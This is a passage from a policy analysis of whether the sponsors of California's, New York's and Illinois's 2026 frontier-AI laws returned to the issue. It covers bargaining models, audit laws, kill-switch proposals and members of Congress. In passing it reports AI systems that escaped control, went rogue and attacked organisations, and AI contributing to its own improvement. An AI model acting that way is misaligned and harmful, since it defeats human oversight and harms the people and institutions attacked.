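In percentage terms, however, the two groups' falls were almost identical, at 64 and 65 per cent. Fergusson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report that the result holds when they use the logarithm of one plus the level of activity. This helps little, because when daily figures are this close to zero, that logarithm almost equals the level of activity. Guerrillas may also have retreated to places the army couldn't easily reach. The Colombian data are consistent with the model but don't strongly support it.

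In the model, a modest AI law has an advantage over a strong one because it leaves most of the danger in place, which keeps its sponsor's expertise in demand and *R* high. The sponsor then has a reason to return to the subject, but also a reason to propose another small measure. A series of new bills is therefore weak evidence that a sponsor is trying to deal with the rest of the danger.

Two differences make the temptation smaller for the sponsors of AI laws. First, no state legislator can eliminate the risks of frontier AI, so a sponsor who passes the strongest available bill will still have a problem to campaign on. Second, the stakes may be higher. Fergusson and colleagues argue that Churchill finished his task because failure would have been a disaster, while Colombian politicians had lived with the guerrillas for decades. A sponsor who really expects an AI catastrophe is closer to Churchill's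 position.

### How a first law changes the next negotiation

Even a sponsor who is eager to return to the subject may find the second bill harder to pass. Buisseret and Bernhardt study a setting where today's law stays in force until a new one replaces it. A proposer offers a policy, and a veto player accepts it if they like it at least as much as the existing one. An election may then replace either of them before the next proposal. For a state bill, the sponsor is roughly the proposer and the governor is roughly the veto player.

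Suppose we measure the strictness of AI rules on a scale where no law is 0. The governor's ideal is 2 and the sponsor's is 12. The governor will accept anything up to 4, because 4 and 0 are equally far from 2. The sponsor proposes 4 and gets it. If the same governor is still in office two years later, the sponsor can't strengthen the law, because the governor already finds it too strict.

Suppose a new governor's ideal is 5. With the law at 4, this governor will accept up to 6, but would accept up to 10 if there were still no law. The first law has made the status quo tolerable to a governor who would otherwise have agreed to a much bigger change. Buisseret and Bernhardt call the choice to wait "stepping back to leap forward."

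But waiting leaves the sponsor much worse off in the present. In the model, the sponsor's loss from a policy is the square of the policy's distance from the sponsor's ideal. The first law reduces that loss from 144 to 64 now. Later, it leaves the sponsor with a law at 6, for a loss of 36, instead of a law at 10, for a loss of 4. The early law therefore gains the sponsor 80 now and loses 32 later. Even a sponsor who is certain that the stricter governor is coming should pass up the law at 4 and wait only if the later period matters at least 2.5 times as much as the present. If the chance of a stricter governor is 50 per cent, and the present one otherwise stays, the later period has to matter at least five times as much.

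The later period may well matter that much if legislators revisit a subject rarely and the next law lasts for decades. But a sponsor who expects deadlock should take what is available now. Buisseret and Bernhardt find that waiting makes sense when the future proposer and veto player are likely to want change in the same direction, whether or not the sponsor favors that direction. If opponents of regulation might soon hold both positions, a strict law would make a hostile governor more dissatisfied and so more willing to accept a drastic reversal.

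Opponents of reform can use the same reasoning. Someone who dislikes regulation may propose more of it today than a supporter would if the next proposer and the next veto player are both likely to want strong rules and the future matters enough. For example, a Conservative government modernised the British House of Lords in 1958 by admitting members who had not inherited their seats, and Labour opposed the change as a "cloak of respectability". Forty years later, a Conservative member of Parliament argued that such reforms had protected the Lords from those who wanted to abolish it.

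Companies that support a modest AI law may be making this calculation. They may also support it because they already follow most of its rules or think it is good policy, and we can't tell which from their support alone.

If a sponsor introduces nothing further after a first law, the reason may be that the governor is satisfied, not that the sponsor has lost interest. In that case, under the model's rule for returning, the first law has reduced *p*, the second bill's chances, and left *R* unchanged. In the example with a strong reputation, a fall in *p* from 50 to 40 per cent was enough to stop the sponsor from returning.

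The model leaves out much of what could bring a sponsor back to a subject or keep one away. In the model, writing a bill takes no time and today's law doesn't affect who wins the next election. It therefore can't show whether a first law reassures the public or builds its sponsor's reputation.

### What legislators do with their bills

No published study appears to have tracked whether legislators return to a subject after passing a first law on it. The closest research covers failed bills and how members divide their work among subjects.

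Legislators often bring failed bills back. *Getting Support from your Colleagues* (2025), a preprint, argues that members of the US House are more likely to reintroduce a bill that had more cosponsors, and give extra weight to support from their own party and from the committee that handled the bill. A revised version, *Bill Reintroduction in the U.S. House* (2025), says that members value both how many people support a bill and how strongly they support it. The sponsor of a law has usually shown that such support exists, which should encourage a second bill.

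But the comparison is loose, because reintroducing a failed bill is easier than improving a law. A member whose bill failed hasn't yet received credit for a law, so the credit for a first one is still available. The member can also reuse everything from the old attempt in arguing for the new one, without conceding that an existing law has disappointed.

Reintroducing a bill doesn't always mean trying to pass it. *The Legislative Recycling Bin*, a dissertation on the US House, found that recycled bills were less likely to succeed, which is partly to be expected, since only bills that have already failed come back. It also found that members who repeatedly introduced a health equity bill wanted to pass it but had other reasons too. Counting the bills a sponsor introduces would therefore overstate the sponsor's effort to change the law.

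Research on specialisation is better evidence of whether lawmakers benefit from staying with a subject. *Foxes vs. Hedgehogs* (Volden and Wiseman, 2020) compared members of both chambers of Congress from 1973 to 2016. The most effective lawmakers had balanced portfolios, neither scattered across many subjects nor confined to one. According to the Batten School's *Members of Congress are specializing less often*, the most effective members devote about half of their legislative agenda to a single issue. Specialisation seems especially useful to senior members and subcommittee chairs.

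Only about 20 per cent of House members and 5 to 10 per cent of senators devote half or more of their bills to one issue. According to a summary from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, most members' portfolios are broader than the most effective ones. If the pattern also holds in state legislatures, a typical sponsor probably spreads effort across subjects even when staying with one would lead to more laws. We would expect this if members gain more from having something to announce to many groups than from getting more bills passed.

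These are associations, so they don't show that a member who specialised would become more effective. Members who already have influence may receive the committee posts that make specialising worthwhile. A legislator who introduces 20 bills a year, one of them on AI, also looks like a generalist but may still work on AI every year. We can therefore infer little about Wiener's future work on AI from his many laws on other subjects.

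### Laws that force a return

Legislators don't choose most of what they work on. Adler and Wilkerson's *Problem Solving and Policy Focal Points* (2013) draws on a 1977 study by Jack Walker, who arranged the US Senate's business on a scale from required to chosen. Yearly budgets and expiring programmes are at the required end, along with problems that a terrorist attack or an oil spill has made impossible to ignore. Members' own projects are at the chosen end and compete for whatever time is left. Adler and Wilkerson quote a Senate committee aide who said in an interview, "Nine out of ten times, we're occupied with expiring legislation."

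An expiry date makes returning to a subject closer to compulsory. A permanent law stays as it is if legislators ignore it, but a temporary one lapses and leaves them with no policy at all, as Adler and Wilkerson explain in *Agenda Scarcity, Problem Solving, and Temporary Legislation* (2013). Congress's first substantive law was temporary: a tax on imports passed in 1789 and due to expire in 1796. Temporary laws have become more common since the 1960s, partly because they make busy legislators review whether a policy works before it fails badly.

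An expiry date makes it much less awkward for the sponsor of a first law to return to its subject. The expiry is reason enough for a new bill, so nobody has to admit that the law fell short. A sponsor who moves on also risks losing the achievement. In the rule, *D* falls towards zero and the value of saving the existing law is added to the left side.

In *Congress works better than many think, new research shows* (2012), a University of Colorado release, Adler and Wilkerson report that programme expiry dates are the best predictors of when big policy changes will occur. Most major programmes expire every four to six years, so lobbyists know well in advance when to press for changes. Congress has had less success on immigration and energy, which have no such schedule. But those subjects also divide the parties deeply, so the missing schedule may explain only part of the difference.

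A forced return needn't produce a stronger law. Wilkerson notes that Congress sometimes renews a programme unchanged, either because it needs little reform or because the parties can't agree on one. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues that temporary laws lack the benefits their supporters claim and harm the political process. States have had mixed experiences with regular reviews of expiring laws, and some have repealed their review systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. Expiry also helps a law's opponents, who can end it by blocking renewal instead of winning a repeal vote.

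The yearly reports required by the three AI laws put less pressure on legislators. An agency can recommend a change, but nothing lapses if the legislature ignores the recommendation. A report may still make it easier for a sponsor to return to the subject, because the sponsor can present an amendment as the agency's advice without calling the original law a mistake.

An accident could put the subject back on the agenda sooner than any report. Adler and Wilkerson cite John Kingdon's observation that people with a policy to promote do best by attaching it to something legislators are already discussing. A sponsor who has kept a stronger bill ready is well placed to do that, and a reputation on the issue is most valuable when people are suddenly looking for someone who understands it. But the original sponsor may not be there when an accident or an expiry date brings the legislature back to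 the subject. If that sponsor has left for another office, someone else will write the new bill and take the credit.

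## Have the sponsors of the first AI laws returned to the issue?

Since governors signed the first AI safety laws, all five of the laws' sponsors have publicly called for further safety measures, mostly in interviews, campaign platforms and a joint letter to AI companies. The two further AI safety laws that California enacted in September 2026 had other lead authors. Scott Wiener has promised a federal bill, but he can't introduce it until he takes his seat in Congress in January 2027.

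The table separates steps on the risks of frontier AI from other technology proposals. It also includes Governors Newsom and Hochul, who signed the California and New York laws.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Step | On frontier safety? | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Wiener | Predicts that audit rules could return under the next governor | Yes | Remark |
| March | Wiener | Promotes the BASED Act, on competition | No | Bill |
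| 27 March | Hochul | Signs the amendment to the RAISE Act | Yes | Law, completing the original deal |
| April | Bores | Proposes taxing AI to compensate displaced workers | No | Campaign proposal |
| By May | Wiener | Campaigns for federal AI standards | Yes | Campaign proposal |
| By June | Bores | Campaigns for mandatory reporting and independent testing | Yes | Campaign proposal |
| 4 September | Wiener, Bores, Gounardes, Edly-Allen, Didech | Ask AI companies to agree to pace development | Yes | Letter |
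| 9 September | Newsom | Signs SB 813 and AB 1405, on AI auditors | Yes | Laws by other authors |
| 18 September | Newsom | Orders a review of stronger rules | Yes | Executive order |
| November | Wiener | Promises to introduce AI safety rules in Congress | Yes | Promise |

### Wiener between Sacramento and Washington

Wiener spoke at a technology policy conference in Washington on 9 February, just over a month after SB 53 took effect. He thought the law would make a good national standard but said it was too soon to judge its effects, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He also predicted that third-party audits, which SB 1047 had required and SB 53 left out, could return under California's next governor.

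Wiener probably didn't think he had finished the job, since he pointed out that his own law lacked an audit provision. He implied that the obstacle was Newsom, which fits the idea that a satisfied governor can block a second bill even when its sponsor is willing. But his prediction didn't commit him to doing anything. He was already running for Congress, and if he won, he would leave Sacramento at about the time the next governor arrived, so someone else would have to write the audit bill.

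In March Wiener was promoting the BASED Act, a bill to stop the largest technology companies from stifling smaller competitors. Semafor reported that its backers included Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, whereas the industry had largely opposed SB 53. The new subject gained Wiener allies in an industry he had fought for two years. The bill doesn't count as a return to frontier safety, because a market with more competitors could still produce dangerous models.

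Wiener returned with another frontier AI bill the year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the technology bill Wiener was promoting the next spring was about competition. The comparison is rough, but this is what we would expect if the credit for a first law had weakened his reason to return to the issue.

We would also expect it if he saw no point in asking the same governor for more, or wanted to see evidence from SB 53 first. The comparison covers only two bills, and he may have worked on smaller AI safety measures in 2026.

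Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress suggests the opposite. Mission Local reported in May that he wanted to take several of California's technology laws national and favoured federal AI standards. His campaign platform goes well beyond SB 53. It calls for a federal regulator under civilian control, minimum safety standards, independent checks that developers meet them, and steep fines. It would also let courts stop the work of a developer that repeatedly and wilfully broke the standards.

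The platform would also strengthen disclosure by requiring developers to publish their complete model specifications, which describe how a model is meant to behave. Federal officials could read anything a company had blacked out. Other proposals on the same page, such as higher unemployment benefits and taxes on companies that profit from AI, address different problems.

In an interview hours after his victory, Wiener also proposed requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down with a "kill switch." According to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), he backed testing and auditing requirements as well, and pointed to legislation by Representative Ro Khanna as a model for the regulator. He said "We need to slow this down" and that he would seek a seat on a select committee on AI if Democrats formed one.

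SB 1047 included audits and a shutdown requirement, so Wiener is asking Congress for things he failed to get from Newsom. This suggests the modest law did not change what he wanted. It is weaker evidence about how much work he will do, because a platform takes far less effort than a bill.

Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that Wiener pledged to introduce AI safety regulation after he is sworn in. If he only adds his name to Khanna's bill, he will have returned to the issue with almost no effort. He may also have little choice, since writing the first major state law doesn't guarantee a new member any power over AI in Congress, as Pho (2026) points out in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*. Wiener was only "cautiously optimistic" that Congress would act.

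### Bores after his defeat

Bores campaigned on more than the RAISE Act required. According to Transformer, he called for mandatory reporting, independent safety testing of frontier models, and well-funded contingency plans that might include a kill switch. Mandatory reporting would largely extend New York's approach to the whole country, but independent testing is not part of New York's law. In April he also proposed taxing the use of AI and shares in frontier AI companies to pay people whose jobs AI displaced, which is a separate issue from catastrophic risk.

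We can't infer much about his motives from these proposals. Donors worried about AI risk were supporting his campaign, and the RAISE Act was his main qualification for Congress, so he had strong electoral reasons to keep talking about the subject until the primary on 23 June.

His later actions are more informative. In early September he posted on X that technology companies had long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat bills requiring third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He had no election left to win that year, and the audits he was defending were in other legislators' bills.

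Bores could run for office again, and a reputation on AI safety would be valuable if he did. In his concession speech he said future victories would be "built on the shoulders of the progress of this campaign". But he stayed with the issue in July, when a politician who had taken it up only for the 2026 primary could have dropped it.

### The letter to the companies

On 4 September Bores, Wiener and Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of Illinois's law, called on AI companies to adopt a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework. Andrew Gounardes and Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsors in New York and Illinois, also signed the call. The companies would negotiate the framework together, and outside bodies would verify their compliance. According to the release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the aim is to pace the development of ever more powerful models until safety research catches up.

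The letter is position taking. The sponsors had no authority over its recipients in this matter, no legislature will vote on it, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. The sponsors could claim credit if the companies agreed, but they had publicly taken the right side even if the companies never replied.

Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) anticipate the objection that they should be passing laws, writing that the framework would not replace government action and that AI is likely to advance faster than governments currently act. The legislative calendar supports their point about speed. Regular sessions in New York and Illinois had finished by early summer, and California's had just ended, so a legislator who wanted to respond to the attack on Hugging Face that week could not have passed a state law in the ordinary way.

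They also asked for an agreement to slow down, which would be hard for one state to impose because it works only if competitors join. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 regulate what each developer discloses and promises. If developers kept to a slowdown agreement, it would reduce the risk more than most disclosure rules would. So the letter could be a sincere attempt to get a result, though we should still count it separately from legislation.

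Eight days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Nothing suggests the legislators' letter prompted the essay. An Anthropic researcher's public resignation had also caused alarm by then, and the companies had their own reasons to worry after their systems escaped control.

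FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reported that ten members of the US House wrote to the Speaker and the minority leader in mid-September, asking them to take up AI legislation immediately. The letter was also position taking, but its recipients could schedule a vote. The representatives argued that the country can't rely on companies' own testing and voluntary incident reports, which is nearly the opposite of asking companies to resolve the issue among themselves.

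The letter shows that Gounardes, Edly-Allen and Didech are still interested in the subject, but whether they have returned to it as lawmakers depends on the bills they have filed in Albany and Springfield. The Illinois sponsors had also had little time to do so, since Governor Pritzker had signed SB 315 only 60 days earlier.

### California's audit laws

California's legislature returned to frontier AI after SB 53, but Wiener played a minor part. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405. Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026.

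SB 813 lets the state recognise competent AI auditors. By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for removing those that misrepresent their work or lose their independence. The organisations will report each year on their methods and funding. They may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, but not payment that depends on the result.

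The enacted text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require anyone to undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system. If someone sues over harm caused by AI, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. This may give companies some reason to volunteer for an audit.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits covered by the law. Auditors must avoid financial interests that could compromise them, and they may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would have started in 2027 and barred auditors from working for a company until 12 months after auditing it.

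SB 813 had also become milder. When the Senate first passed it in January 2026, by 31 votes to 7, it would have created a new AI Standards and Safety Commission. The final version gave the work to an existing agency, and the Senate approved it by 37 to 0. Nobody voted against the final version, perhaps because it no longer created a commission, or because AI agents had broken into several organisations in the meantime.

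These bills were less of a response to SB 53 than their signing dates suggest. Legislators introduced both on 21 February 2025, seven months before SB 53 became law, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026) and California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill AB1405* (2025). Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, was behind SB 813. The legislature continued to pursue both bills after SB 53 became law.

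Wiener was a coauthor of AB 1405 when Bauer-Kahan introduced it, and Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) records his vote for SB 813 in the Judiciary Committee in April 2025. He took both steps before he had a frontier AI law to take credit for, so they can't show whether he returned to the issue after getting one.

The politicians who enacted the audit laws again claimed to be first. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney called SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation" framework while describing it as voluntary. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) applied the same phrase to the standards in both laws and quoted Newsom on California's "nation-leading action".

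Illinois had required audits two months earlier, so California was first only in setting up a state system for approving and registering auditors. The two claims are compatible because they concern different parts of auditing. Together, the laws would make a reasonable audit system, but they apply in different states. Illinois's compulsory audits start in 2028, a year before California must open its registry.

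McNerney and Bauer-Kahan had no first law of their own to defend, yet their laws are also modest. A legislator who takes up a subject after someone else can still claim to be the first to do something new, without requiring much more of developers than the first law did.

### The governors

Newsom returned to AI safety sooner than the electoral account might suggest, given that he already had a law to claim credit for. Nine days after signing the two audit laws, he ordered state officials to speed them up and asked experts to consider stronger rules, including an emergency shutoff for frontier models, a requirement he had earlier vetoed as part of SB 1047. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) attributes the order to alarm over incidents in which AI systems went rogue.

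As CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* noted, the order did not make any company install a shutoff. But on 18 November Newsom released the panel's proposals, and they amount to a list of ways to strengthen SB 53:

| Subject | SB 53 | Panel's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 48 hours, with more kinds of incident covered |
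| Outside testing | Not required | Required, by auditors the state licenses |
| Shutdown | Not required | Developers must show they can shut models down, and officials may order it |
| Whistleblowers | Protects certain employees | Also protects contractors and former employees |
| AI used to design AI | No limits | The state may set limits, and developers disclose the computing power used |
| Level of safety | Developer sets its own | The state sets standards |

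The panel also suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies, instead of letting companies choose. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. SB 813 leaves that problem largely unsolved because it lets companies pay the organisations that assess them.

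Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so he will never have to decide whether to sign these proposals. He presented them in Washington as a blueprint, and Jefferson Public Radio describes him as widely expected to run for president. Endorsing a kill switch therefore let him take a strong position on AI without risking a fight over the bill's text. His order to speed up the audit laws was more than position taking, because he had the authority to issue it and his officials had to act on it.

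His return also suggests that admitting a first law was inadequate needn't harm a politician much. Newsom vetoed a shutdown requirement, signed a law without one, and then asked for one within a year. The attacks by AI agents gave him a reason for changing his mind that he would not have had in 2025.

Hochul's record is harder to interpret. She signed an amendment to the RAISE Act in March 2026, but it only carried out the terms on which she had agreed to sign the act. The amendment therefore reflects what she wanted from the first law and doesn't show whether she would support a second.

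### Legislators without a first law

If credit for a first law made legislators less interested in the issue, legislators without one should have been more active in 2026, and several members of Congress were. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

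Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same month. It would require audits and allow the commerce secretary to restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

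Members of Congress who had not sponsored a first law wrote demanding bills while the five sponsors of the state laws wrote a letter, but the two groups had different opportunities to legislate. Congress was meeting for part of that summer and autumn, when the state legislatures mostly weren't. Its members could also draft bills for the whole country, and the five sponsors had no vote in Congress.

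The comparison is also unfair because it counts only the members of Congress who acted. WLRN's September round-up of AI safety proposals names at least eleven members behind them, about 2 per cent of the 535 in Congress, whereas all five state sponsors took at least one public step on frontier AI that month. The sponsors were unusually active compared with Congress as a whole, but they had already chosen to work on the subject and would probably have been more active than average even without a law.

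Lieu shows that a legislator can build a reputation on an issue without enacting anything on this scale. In the previous Congress he was co-chair of a House task force on AI that Obernolte chaired, and House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus in November. He wanted his bill passed before the end of the year and was drafting another on testing, audits and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He had a reason to keep working on AI that did not depend on whether he could still claim credit for a first law.

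His bill was also not obviously better targeted than SB 53. It covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill's definitions might exclude the event that prompted it. Legislators new to the issue can propose strong powers and still leave gaps that a more experienced sponsor might have noticed.

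McNerney and Bauer-Kahan are a closer comparison for Wiener because they worked in the same legislature, under the same governor, in the same session. In 2026 they passed frontier AI measures while he was promoting a competition bill. But they had started their bills in early 2025, when Wiener was working on SB 53, so all three may have just finished what they had begun.

### What else could explain the record

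The three laws are too recent for us to judge whether their sponsors have lost interest for good. In early December 2026, SB 53 was about 14 months old and had been in force for 11 months, the RAISE Act was not quite a year old, and SB 315 was five months old. A sponsor who files nothing in that time may be waiting to see how the law works, and a few speeches in the first year don't show that a sponsor will keep returning to the subject.

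Wiener and Bores were also running for Congress for much of the period. Campaigning gave them less time for state bills and more reason to make federal promises, which could explain both Wiener's shift away from frontier AI bills in Sacramento and his tougher platform. Their behavior after the elections is less affected by this problem. Bores kept speaking about AI safety for at least two months after his defeat, and Wiener spoke about it within hours of his victory. But those periods are short, and Wiener will face voters again in 2028.

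Public alarm is the most serious complication in interpreting events after July. AI agents had attacked governments, banks and private companies, and Lieu, Khanna and others were calling for urgent action. *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Khanna calling for criminal penalties and a ban on AI that improves itself. When nearly everyone interested in a subject becomes more active at once, a sponsor's activity is weak evidence of the effect of having written a first law.

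The July attack can't have caused all of the sponsors' demands, though, because Wiener spoke about the return of audits in February and Bores proposed independent testing before his June primary. It could have caused the September letter and Newsom's order. A report that METR published the day before Wiener's November interview clearly influenced him. Many readers took the report as evidence that AI at Anthropic was contributing to its own improvement, and Wiener called it "very concerning".

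Wiener's campaign page is harder to date, because the campaign may have revised it after May. But he already wanted outside audits and a shutdown requirement in 2024, long before the incidents and before any frontier AI bill of his had become law. His views on what the law should contain appear to have been fairly stable, but he did not always put them into a bill. For most of 2026 he was in a legislature whose governor had already rejected those ideas once.

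Overall, the evidence goes against the strongest version of the idea, that sponsors take the credit and then drop the subject. A weaker version could still be true. Credit for SB 53 may have made Wiener slightly less willing to work on a second frontier AI bill in his last year in Sacramento, but we can't distinguish that from a sensible decision to wait for a new governor based on the record.

### Who takes over in Sacramento and Albany

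California's next governor seems more favourable to stronger rules. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised early legislation to require fuller reporting of incidents and give the state "real shutdown authority". This partly bears out Wiener's February prediction, although Wiener was talking about audits, not shutdowns or reporting. If Becerra keeps his word, the obstacle that may have discouraged Wiener will be gone, but Wiener will be leaving for Washington at about the same time.

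Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who chairs the Senate committee that oversees technology, is one of several legislators in a position to take up the subject. He had planned autumn hearings on AI before the September warnings made it urgent. He told the Los Angeles Times that the state's rules don't go far enough and that California regulates barbers and sandwich shops more heavily than AI (*Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible 'kill switch'*, 2026). In January 2026 he voted for SB 813 in the Appropriations Committee.

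In October, California lawmakers questioned AI company executives and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). McNerney also remains in the Senate, where he and Cabaldon won four-year terms in 2024. The expert panel has given them a ready-made list of amendments to SB 53. Either could present a shutdown law as another first, since none of the three state laws contains a shutdown power.

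They can't have filed any of this yet, because California legislators can't introduce bills for the new session until 7 December 2026, and the new sessions in New York and Illinois begin in January.

In Albany, the future of the issue depends more on the original sponsors. Bores's Assembly term ends at the close of 2026. Gounardes, who sponsored the same act in the Senate, was not seeking higher office, so New York could keep one of its two sponsors. He would also find it easier than Bores to defend a second bill, because he never ran for Congress on the first.
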